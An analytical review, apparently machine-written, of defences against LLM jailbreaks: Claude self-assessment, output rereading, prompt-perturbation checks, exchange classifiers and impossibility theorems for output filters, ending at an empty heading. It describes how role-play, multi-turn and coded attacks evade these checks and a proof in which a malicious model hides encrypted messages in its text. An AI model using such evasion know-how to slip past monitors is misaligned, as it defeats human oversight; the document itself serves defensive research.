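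*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic trained Claude to assess conversations. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the complete safety rules and wrote example assessments of many conversations. Anthropic then fine-tuned Claude to reproduce these assessments. The fine-tuning penalized only errors in the assessment, not errors in predicting the user's messages or Claude's earlier answers, so that Claude would learn to assess harmful conversations without learning to produce them.

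In the reinforcement learning that followed, according to 凤凰网, Claude assessed simulated conversations and was scored on having a valid format, the right verdict on harm, the right category, the right subcategory, a correct report of whether it had refused, and a priority score close to the teacher's.

The same article reports a test on four sizes of model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. This strongly supports the claim that the judge improves with the model, although all the models tested had received the special training. Separate detectors also improve with size, as Sharma and colleagues found with Anthropic's own classifiers, but self-assessment gives the operator the larger detector without running one beside the target model. A new model would still need the two stages of training before it could produce assessments in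 this form.

Anthropic also removed all examples of cyber attacks or financial fraud from the training data and tested the model on those subjects. 凤凰网 reports that the detection rate hardly fell, and that it stayed at 80% or above for fraud. Claude presumably already knew a good deal about fraud from pre-training and safety training, and lacked examples of it only in the training for this assessment. The result is still useful to an operator who has to deal with a form of misuse before collecting examples of it.

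The instruction can also include exceptions. For example, an administrator can state which systems legitimate security testers have permission to attack, and Claude then approves work on those systems while still flagging attacks on others.

### What the 78% measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also a prompted language model, so these figures measure agreement between models, and the share of harmful conversations that Claude catches could be higher or lower.

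Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a large sample are harmful. The reference classifier flags 900 of them and, by mistake, 100 harmless ones. Claude's self-assessment agrees with 780 of these 1,000 flags. If Claude makes the same mistakes as the reference, the 780 include all 100 harmless conversations, and Claude also misses the 100 harmful ones that the reference missed. It therefore catches 680 harmful conversations, or 68%. If Claude makes none of the reference's mistakes, all 780 are harmful and it also catches the 100 that the reference missed, for a total of 880, or 88%. Those 100 would count as false positives, because the reference labels them harmless.

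The training makes shared mistakes likely. Claude learned to assess conversations by copying a stronger model, and 凤凰网 notes that it inherits that teacher's blind spots. If the reference classifier resembles the teacher, the 78% partly measures how well Claude copied the teacher. The 96% for the largest of the four sizes has a similar problem. It is also so far above Fable 5's 78% that the two figures presumably come from different test sets, so the trend across sizes deserves more weight than the 96% itself.

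Operators would want better agreement on high-priority cases, and we would expect it if serious cases are more clear-cut. Some of the disagreement on other cases may concern borderline requests that two careful people would also label differently.

Evidence from actual use does not depend on the reference labels. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Such discoveries show that self-assessment adds to Anthropic's other defences, but not how much misuse all of the defences missed.

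### Rereading the answer outside the conversation

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) again has the model judge its answer in a new context, and tests this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The defence has two layers and needs no training. The input layer puts markers around the user's message, tells the model to treat everything between them as data, and adds a reminder of its safety obligations. In the output layer, the same model rereads its answer in a new context that contains only the answer and an instruction to review it for harm. If the one-word verdict is "harmful", the system sends a refusal instead.

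An earlier design applied the protection only to prompts that a classifier marked as risky. The classifier marked 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so Bayoumi and colleagues decided to check everything.

The attacks used 300 requests from HarmBench. The tests of harmless use drew on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts written to resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. In the rows for repeated attacks, another language model had up to ten attempts at each request. All figures are percentages.

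| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| Attack success, input layer only | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Attack success, both layers | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| Repeated attacks, no defence | 74.3 | 47.7 |
| Repeated attacks, both layers | 45.0 | 11.7 |
| Safe prompts refused, no defence | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Safe prompts refused, both layers | 19.6 | 25.6 |
| Unsafe prompts refused, no defence | 88.5 | 96.5 |
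| Unsafe prompts refused, both layers | 90.0 | 98.0 |

On Qwen, 55 harmful answers got past the input layer and 29 got past both layers, so the rereading step caught 26 of the 55, or 47%. On Llama it caught 6 of 18, or 33%. Both rates are far below the 98% in LLM Self Defense. The answers here were probably harder to judge, because the input layer had already stopped the easier attacks and nobody selected the answers for being explicitly harmful. Operators should expect a small model without special training to perform closer to these rates than to 98%.

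Rereading caused only 16 of the defended Qwen's 49 refusals of safe prompts and 4 of Llama's 64, which is 6.4% and 1.6% of all the safe prompts. The rest came from the input layer and the models themselves. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that a configuration that uses less computation may be possible, and rereading without the input layer would be the obvious one to test.

### Whether a fooled model can be a sound judge

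The main objection to all of these methods is that the judge has the same weights as the model that was just jailbroken. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small moderation model may understand less, but it is isolated from the prompt that jailbroke the target model. O'Shei would combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model cannot override.

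In PARDEN, Llama 2 judged its own harmful answers better than those of other models, which suggests that a model can recognize the kind of harm it can be led into producing. Its false positive rate was 2.0% with its own harmful instructions and 7.4% with Mistral's. For abuse, the rates were 0.4% with its own outputs, 1.1% with Mistral's and 10.7% with Claude's. In LLM Self Defense, both models caught 98% of their own harmful answers and 100% of the other model's, a difference of one answer in 50.

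However, those tests are unusually favourable to judging the answer in a new context. Attacks from the earlier literature had worked on only 60 of PARDEN's 520 harmful requests, so the researchers obtained most of the harmful answers by starting the model's reply with words of agreement. That kind of attack leaves no trace once the finished answer is in a new conversation. But if an attack makes the model write its answer in a misleading form, the answer is still disguised in the new conversation. Bayoumi and colleagues make the same point about their own defence.

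They also argue that the rereading step fails independently of the input defences, because it does not depend on the model obeying an instruction while it reads the attacker's text. Their results on Qwen support this. Of the requests that defeated the markers under repeated attack, 73% also defeated the safety reminder. On the fixed prompts, adding the reminder to the markers lowered attack success by only two points, and adding the rereading step lowered it by almost nine more.

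A new context does not give a model judgement it lacks, as the test with Mistral showed. Under repeated attack, the rates were 45.0% for Qwen and 11.7% for Llama, but most of this gap seems to come from how well each model resists the attack in the first place. With only the safety reminder, the rates were already 60.3% for Qwen and 16.3% for Llama, and on the fixed prompts Llama recognised a smaller share of its harmful answers than Qwen did. These figures cast doubt on the explanation from Bayoumi and colleagues, who attribute the gap to dependence on the model's own judgement.

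Keeping the conversation lets Claude see that a user asked for a fake review, or that ten innocent questions add up to a dangerous one. But it also keeps the attacker's text in view, so a role or an argument that persuaded the model once could persuade it again. Claude's special training may teach it to judge the conversation from the outside when the instruction arrives, and the agreement rates on Fable 5 suggest that it usually does. But those rates describe conversations in general, most of which probably involve no elaborate jailbreak. Anthropic uses self-assessment for later review, and 凤凰网 reports that the method did poorly when used to block attackers live. The article adds that a model able to deceive a user in its answer could go on lying in its report.

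A direct test would ask the same model the same question about the same answers, with and without the conversation. Bayoumi and colleagues cite LLM Self Defense as evidence that a model catches harmful content in a new context that it would have missed in the original one, but that paper tested only the new context. A direct test would need both persuasive jailbreaks, which should favour removing the conversation, and requests whose harm lies in their purpose, which should favour keeping it.

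## Are jailbreak prompts more fragile than ordinary ones?

SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth and JailGuard all rely on the assumption that a small change breaks an attack but leaves an ordinary request intact. However, an attack that works through its meaning survives a rewording that preserves that meaning. And when a harmless request has many good answers, such as a request for a story, its altered copies may get very different replies.

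Varied answers are mainly a problem for JailGuard, because a vote that counts refusals is not affected by differences between helpful answers. An attack that still works after the prompt is reworded gets past both kinds of check.

### Attacks in ordinary language

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit of defences that alter or inspect prompts, tested 100 jailbreak prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the prompts came from more than 40 public sources, such as forums and code repositories. The researchers call these attacks semantic, meaning that the text is fluent and contains no short passage whose removal would make the attack fail. Many set up a role-play or an invented persona. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what each of six defences assumes and what the data should look like if the assumption fails. They used Llama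 Guard 3 to judge the answers, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

Three of the six defences vote over the model's responses to altered copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of the characters swapped, and SemanticSmooth used seven rewrites. Self-Denoised Smoothing hid 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies and had the model fill the gaps. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. The other two defences are a perplexity filter and a monitor that adds up evidence over the turns of a conversation. The tests produced 13,800 records, including 6,000 from the conversation monitor and 3,000 from the perplexity filter.

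The table shows attack success rates, as percentages, for attacks that consist of a single message.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | Self-Denoised | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 62.5 | 28 | 43 | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 20 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
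| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 13.2 | 11.5 |

The audit sorts the failures into three kinds, the first of which it calls a locality violation. SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check rely on the harmful part being in one short stretch of text, but these attacks spread it over the whole prompt. Erase-and-Check's average stayed at 13.16% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

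SemanticSmooth and Self-Denoised Smoothing fail when the attack lies in the prompt's meaning, because they rewrite or restore the text while preserving that meaning. The 70% of a role-play prompt that remains visible is usually enough to infer the rest, so a model that fills the gaps rebuilds the attack.

The last kind is a distributional failure, in which attacks score like ordinary text. No prompt had a high enough perplexity for the filter to flag it. The conversation monitor was tested on different attacks, which spread a request over four innocent-looking turns. It flagged 12.1% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15.1% of the others. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single-message attacks but was jailbroken in 75.7% of the four-turn conversations. A consistency check that alters only the latest message would probably do no better than the monitor, since that message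 may be harmless on its own.

For single messages, the evidence comes almost entirely from Granite and Phi-4, because the other four models refused every attack even without a defence. Not all of this evidence supports the audit's conclusion. Hiding and restoring tokens halved attack success on Granite, a drop too large to attribute to chance even across the 30 model-defence pairs tested. So some fluent attacks fail when enough of their text changes.

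### Why noise could raise attack success

Under SmoothLLM, Phi-4's result rose from 24 successes in 100 prompts to 38. The audit calls this a 14% increase, but it is 14 percentage points, or 58% in relative terms. The reported p-value is about 0.03, uncorrected for the 30 comparisons. The test also treats the two runs as if they used different prompts. If all 24 original successes were among the 38, the 14 new ones would be much stronger evidence of an increase than a p-value of 0.03 indicates.

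As the audit describes them, Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter can only block prompts, so neither can make an attack succeed. Yet in the same table, DeepSeek's rate rose from 0 to 11% with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma's rose from 0 to 5% with the perplexity filter. These increases presumably come from randomness in newly generated answers, errors by the judge or differences in how the researchers ran the tests, which may also account for part of the change on Phi-4.

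The audit's explanation is that swapping characters leaves the story and its request readable but makes the text look less like the requests the model learned to refuse. A model that only just refused the clean prompt may then answer the noisy one. If so, more noise should widen the gap on borderline models, and the researchers propose testing this.

Running the same prompt again can also turn a refusal into compliance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 70,080 responses from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got a refusal in some runs and an answer in others.

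Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely. Even in the worst case, where every vulnerable prompt works about three times in four, voting over ten fresh answers multiplies the expected success rate by only about 1.23. That would raise Phi-4's rate from 24% to about 30%. A rise to 38% requires either harm from the noise itself or some chance variation.

### When every answer is the same

A check that compares answers can also fail because the target model is too consistent. Semantic entropy, which researchers devised to detect made-up facts, measures the spread of meanings among several answers to the same prompt. The operator groups the answers by meaning and computes

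H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c), summed over the groups c,

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Two refusals, two harmful answers and one evasive reply give an H of 1.05, while five refusals give 0. If a jailbreak sets the model's safety training against its training to follow instructions, its answers should vary and H should be high.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents tested this idea. On Llama and Qwen models and two collections of harmful requests, semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. Simpler measures of how much the answers differed did better. In 73% to 97% of the misses, the model gave nearly the same stock refusal every time. The study concludes that stronger safety training makes the method less effective because it makes refusals more predictable.

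That account is right about detecting attacks but too pessimistic about protecting users, because a prompt that always gets a refusal has done no harm. JailGuard's rule for unanimous refusals already covers those cases. Without them, the misses are somewhere between 3% and 26% of the harmful prompts. *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers with expected safe responses, using a score that is sensitive to negation, and flags the outliers.

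How the study was produced affects how far to trust it. Trehan and Chopra built a pipeline of six agents, and a coding agent wrote the programs, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. They estimate that AI did at least 95% of the design, execution and writing. The agents first tried to show that semantic entropy works. When it did not, one of them changed the question to why it fails.

The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to a 2025 conference that required AI systems as first authors. Three AI reviewers and one human recommended acceptance, three of the four only narrowly, and the organisers audited the code. The reviewers objected that the study covered only one version of semantic entropy and two model families. People had to step in when the AI agents overlooked degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results. The exact percentages therefore deserve some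 caution, though the mechanism is easy to believe.

Uncertainty can still be informative once refusals are filtered out. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, 2026) generate ten tokens of a single answer, set aside any answer with a refusal phrase, and score the rest by how improbable their tokens were, giving more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. With Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for harmless prompts, 0.12 for plainly harmful ones and 0.44 for disguised attacks. With Vicuna, which has little safety training, disguised attacks scored 0.16 and harmless prompts 0.19, so the method did not work.

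Rubenbauer and colleagues' threshold flags about a quarter of harmless prompts by design. Their disguises also insert strange strings into the text. None of the three groups of prompts included harmless requests with the same insertions, so some of the extra uncertainty may come from the odd formatting rather than a conflict over safety.

### Searching for the change that breaks an attack

Defenders of the fragility assumption can answer that random noise is a poor way to find a prompt's weak point. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, argue that attack methods need many rounds of refinement to find a prompt that works. They conclude that successful prompts must be surrounded by ones that fail, and that the right perturbation will bring the refusal back.

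Their detector changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, instead of the text. It tries one disruption after another and flags the prompt as soon as the model refuses. The researchers first tried disruption strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05. At least one strength produced a refusal for every attack, but none did for harmless prompts. Changing the last token worked better than changing the most harmful words, which suggests that an attack does not depend on a few keywords.

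About 90% of the successful disruptions had moved a token close to one of three other tokens, so the practical version tries those directions first and then searches at random. The table compares the percentage of attacks that succeed against this version and against SmoothLLM. RandomSearch here combines a suffix found by search with a prompt template, I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own collection of persuasion strategies.

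| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SmoothLLM | Vicuna, search | Qwen2.5, no defence | Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM | Qwen2.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 | 4 | 1 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| RandomSearch | 89 | 68 | 11 | 85 | 72 | 2 |
| I-FSJ | 95 | 55 | 0 | 91 | 60 | 1 |
| PAIR | 69 | 55 | 0 | 31 | 25 | 4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75 | 52 | 26 | 60 | 53 | 29 |

The search clearly beats random characters, but it relies on a weaker kind of fragility, since only one of dozens of disruptions has to succeed. Lin and colleagues found that refusals and harmful answers alternate as the noise grows stronger. This does not fit Robey and colleagues' k-unstable suffixes, which always fail once enough characters have changed.

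The argument from refinement also does not cover hand-written templates. People reuse a template with many different requests, so it already works when its most important words change. AutoDAN-Turbo, whose prompts are fluent, was the hardest attack to detect, with detection rates of 52% to 68% on three open models. The detector flagged at most 2% of ordinary instructions, but few ordinary instructions would come close to being refused. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test, because the method needs only one refusal in many tries to flag a prompt.

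Outsiders cannot change the embeddings of commercial models, so the researchers find disruptions on an open model and turn them into replacement words. This method caught 71% of PAIR attacks and 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on GPT-4.1, and 83% and 76% on Gemini 2.5. With only one replacement per prompt, the rates fell to between 18% and 33%.

### DoubtProbe's reconstruction test

In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) check the consistency of the prompt instead of the answers. They observe that many attacks keep the harmful goal but scatter it through the text or hide it in a structure such as a program. DoubtProbe therefore takes the prompt apart, puts it back together and checks whether the result is consistent with the original.

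1. A language model breaks the prompt into labelled pieces of content, without judging whether it is safe.
2. A second call rebuilds the prompt from those pieces alone.
3. A third call compares the original, the pieces and the reconstruction, and objects if something important has gone missing.

In parallel, another call checks the original prompt for harmful intent. The system blocks the prompt if either branch flags it. The target model writes its answer in the meantime, but the user sees it only if the prompt passes.

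Yin and colleagues also ran each branch separately. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2.5-72B, as percentages. "Optimised prompts" is the average across four collections, including GCG and random search. CodeAttack hides requests in code-like structures, and DAN prompts tell the model to play a character without rules.

| Attack | No defence | Reconstruction only | Intent check only | Both |
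|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompts | 26.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| CodeAttack | 15.2 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| PAIR | 45.1 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| DAN | 42.8 | 42.3 | 32.6 | 24.9 |

Reconstruction works very well on code-like attacks, which often get past the intent check. Using both branches cut the success rate of one type, built around a Python stack, from 96.9% to 0.2%. Reconstruction did almost nothing against DAN, because a coherent role-play comes through it intact.

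The combined result for DAN is also better than the two branches' separate results would imply. Reconstruction alone lowered the rate by half a percentage point, so adding it to the intent check should have lowered the rate from 32.6% to about 32.1% at best, but the combined rate was 24.9%. The verdicts or the target model's answers must have varied between runs.

DoubtProbe refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless prompts that look suspicious. Attack programs that could adapt to it succeeded 4% to 22% of the time. In the same tests, SmoothLLM let through 1.5% of the DAN prompts, but it also refused more than 95% of the harmless prompts, so this result isn't evidence that role-play prompts are fragile.

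### Which attacks are fragile

The assumption that jailbreak prompts are more fragile than ordinary ones holds best for gibberish suffixes and for requests hidden in code-like structures, although the result for code-like structures depends on reconstruction rather than random noise. The result for suffixes also varies by model. On Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM lowered GCG's success rate only from 19% to 12%, a far smaller drop than on the models of 2023. Prompts reworded by another language model, such as PAIR's, seldom break under random character changes but often break under a change that the defender has searched for. The assumption fails for requests spread over several harmless-looking turns, at least if the check alters one message at a time.

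The evidence is unsettled for role-play and persona prompts. In JailGuard's tests on GPT-3.5, translation exposed 90% of jailbreak templates, while in the audit, rewriting did not help Granite and Phi-4. The results may differ partly because the checks use different decision rules. JailGuard can detect an attack that fails on just one altered copy, whereas the audit tested only methods that take a vote across copies. However, the audit also reports that SemanticSmooth's rewrites of a given prompt tended to be all safe or all jailbroken. A check that looks for one odd answer would also miss prompts whose rewrites were all jailbroken.

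An experiment on current models could settle this. For each kind of attack, researchers would take jailbreak prompts that usually work and pair each with a harmless request that uses the same framing, such as a cooking question inside a role-play. They would send every prompt 20 times unaltered and 20 times with alterations, then compare how often the model refuses. The unaltered runs would separate the effect of the alterations from ordinary randomness, which JailGuard's tests did not do. The harmless requests would show whether the check reacts to harm or only to the framing.

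Paraphrases of the harmless requests could also help set the threshold. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi shows how to use them to guarantee a false positive rate for any classifier, provided that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are interchangeable.

The researchers would need to publish the refusal rate for each prompt, because an average can hide attacks that keep working however the prompt is altered. The curve that Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted to suffixes can hide them too.

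## Can harm be seen in the answer alone?

A harm detector can work even when an attack still succeeds after every alteration of the prompt, but only if the harm is visible in the text the detector receives. Researchers disagree about how much text that should be. Pi and colleagues gave the detector in MLLM-Protector only the answer, so an attacker's role-play or false excuse in the prompt cannot influence the detector directly.

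Some answers can't be understood without the question. "Yes, about twice that amount" is harmless if the user asked about flour but may be dangerous if they asked about sleeping pills. Other answers look alarming on their own but are legitimate in context, such as a murder scene in a novel or a historian's account of a massacre. Piet and colleagues observe that response-based detectors often flag toxic text that no jailbreak produced.

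Whether that counts as an error depends on the purpose of the check. The operator of a children's site may want to block toxic text whatever prompted it. Piet and colleagues wanted to find new jailbreaks, so their "active monitor" uses the answer only as a first step. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the monitor separates the framing from the request, attaches the framing to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers those too. If it does, the framing is a jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the researchers' regularly retrained prompt classifier missed 0.2%. But the monitor was better at finding kinds of attack missing from the classifier's training data, such as GCG.

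How much the prompt helps a detector also depends on the kind of harm. A working recipe for a nerve agent is equally dangerous whether or not the user claims to be a novelist, so the detector loses little by ignoring the claim. The prompt matters much more for the fake product reviews that PARDEN missed.

### How much the answer adds to the prompt

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how well a prompt alone predicts harm. They sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Another language model then labelled 41,944 prompt-answer pairs by whether the answer complied with a malicious intent. Two people checked 1,050 of the labels and agreed with 95% and 93% of them.

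About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious in their original collections, but only 509 prompts, or 8.5%, drew a harmful answer from any of the seven models. Of those 509, 159 worked on exactly one model and 18 worked on all seven. An input filter that blocked every prompt labeled malicious would therefore have blocked many that drew no harmful answer.

The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts and answers together, then tested them with and without the answer. The table gives the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which summarises precision over all thresholds. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.036, the share of harmful pairs in the test. The precision figures are for one chosen threshold.

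| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and answer | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7% | 75% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 48% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49% | 58% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 46% | 61% |

Almost all of Llama Guard 3's improvement over guessing came from seeing the answer. The other four classifiers did much better than guessing when given only the prompt, but more than half of the pairs they flagged were harmless. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained only on prompts might have done better. They did not test classifiers on answers without prompts, so their results show that the answer helps but not that a detector needs both the prompt and the answer.

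The harm in this test was also fairly easy to detect. Given the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they reached on the full answer, and for four of the five, most of the gain came within the first 10%. The opening usually shows whether the model is refusing, and a detector needs little else when the request is direct, though harm would be harder to detect in a disguised answer.

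A detector that reads both the prompt and the answer may learn to classify based on the prompt alone, as an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 did.

### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers included an output classifier that read only the answer, so attackers could get past it with coded wording.

Disguises of this general kind make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, though a reader could still understand the answer without the prompt. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

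The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone. While the target model writes, the classifier scores the whole exchange again after each batch of new tokens. It keeps its computations for the earlier text in memory, so it processes only the new tokens each time. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer. The exchange classifier required no special training, because the researchers took the existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and applied it to the answers as well.

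To compare the systems, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could find a jailbreak that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer when graded against a list of expected details. The intervals in the table assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution.

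| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Failures per thousand queries | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 95% interval | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the older system, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, but chance could easily explain this result. If both systems had the same true rate, the exchange classifier would account for 3.7 of the 15 failures on average, given its share of the queries, and for two or fewer about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of this size by the usual statistical standard, Anthropic would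 need about two million queries against each system. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one tester who finds a weakness may submit several attacks based on it.

Testers also reported taking longer to break the exchange classifier. The one attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four against the older system, though a single attack is weak evidence. The improvement does not seem to come from blocking more traffic overall, since the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic in its first week and the older system refused 0.073%.

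The guarded models also differed, and one may have been easier to jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because the earlier study of Constitutional Classifiers found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

The size of the classifiers may matter more. The older system used a model smaller than Haiku to check the answers, whereas the new system used Haiku to check the whole exchange. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false positive rate, so some of the improvement could come from size rather than context. Testing a Haiku classifier on answers alone would separate the two explanations. Until someone runs that test, the best argument for the exchange classifier is that it can detect disguises that an answer-only detector of any size could not. The red-team result is consistent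 with that argument but adds little support for it.

### What the reader of an answer knows

An exchange classifier still has no access to what the user knows but never wrote down. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that this makes perfect filtering impossible. An encoded version of a forbidden text is just as useful to someone who can decode it, and any innocent text could be the encoded version of a forbidden one. Without information about which codes the user can read, a filter would have to block everything or allow everything.

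The argument applies even to a filter with unlimited computing power. But it assumes that the model can apply any code it is given and that the user might know any code. In practice, the user usually has to explain the code to the model, and an exchange classifier can read the explanation.

### The output-filter theorem

Ball and colleagues let the filter read both the prompt and the answer, and limit its computing power instead. Their 2025 theorem uses a hypothetical function, the harm oracle H, which scores a harmless text 0 and gives higher scores to more harmful texts. The scores represent what would actually happen in the world, so neither the model nor the filter can use the oracle during operation. However, the developers may have trained the filter on examples of the oracle's scores.

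The filter may do more computation than the target model, but not enough to break strong encryption. Formally, it can take up to 2^(ελ) steps, where λ sets the strength of the encryption and ε is a constant between 0 and 1.

The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that anyone can solve given enough time, but that take a secret to solve quickly. The puzzle in the proof is to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. The slow way is to start with r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after each step. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not speed it up.

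Whoever made the puzzle knows the prime factors of n and can take a shortcut. For example, suppose n = 33 (3 × 11), r = 2 and t = 5. Squaring five times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. The shortcut first divides 2⁵ by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 12. It then computes 2¹² = 4,096, which also leaves 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut remains fast even when t is so large that the squarings would take centuries.

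Under these assumptions, take any model M whose answers vary enough. There is then a malicious model M′, which runs at a similar speed, and a new oracle H′ with three properties:

- H′ almost always agrees with H about the answers of M.
- H′ judges the answers of M′ to be harmful.
- No filter within the limit can distinguish the answers of M′ from those of M by more than a negligible margin.

At any threshold, the filter's detection rate on the malicious model M′ is therefore practically the same as its false positive rate on the ordinary model M, so it could not stop M′ without also blocking M.

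In the proof, M′ hides a message in the randomness of its text. A language model picks each token partly at random, using a string of random bits. M′ replaces those bits with an encrypted message locked with a time-lock puzzle. The encrypted message looks random, so the text looks like an ordinary answer from M. Someone who knows the probabilities M assigns to each token can recover the bits from the text, but cannot read the message without solving the puzzle. H′ solves the puzzle and rates the answer by the harm in the message. The proof does not require H′ to run in a reasonable time, because H′ is a mathematical function that represents consequences.

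The result therefore depends largely on how Ball and colleagues define harm. In the main version of the proof, no real reader could solve the puzzle, so the text is harmful only because H′ counts the hidden message. They note that a shorter puzzle would make H′ easier to compute. But the theorem would then cover only filters that use much less computation than is needed to solve the puzzle.

None of this shows that ordinary harmful text is hard to detect. Ball and colleagues state that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. Readable weapon instructions are dangerous partly because people can understand them, and a detector can look for the same content. The theorem also proves only that a malicious model can exist, not that an ordinary model would hide messages this way when a user jailbreaks it.

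Ball and colleagues are more concerned with answers whose consequences are hard to foresee. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch every such answer. They conclude more broadly that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. That is right about guarantees that must cover every possible model, but a filter can still catch most of the harmful answers that a particular model produces.

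Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, similarly distinguish perfect filtering from useful filtering. They consider a model that can produce any text. A program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that do damage when run, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do.

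For a ban of that second kind, every filter misclassifies infinitely many outputs. Those outputs could still be so rare that the filter is almost always right in use, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because the list of forbidden texts is finite. Ball and colleagues address the separate question of whether such a filter could run fast enough. For software, Amer and colleagues favour a monitor that watches a program's actions and can stop each one, rather than a filter that has to predict them from the text.

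### Harm spread over several answers

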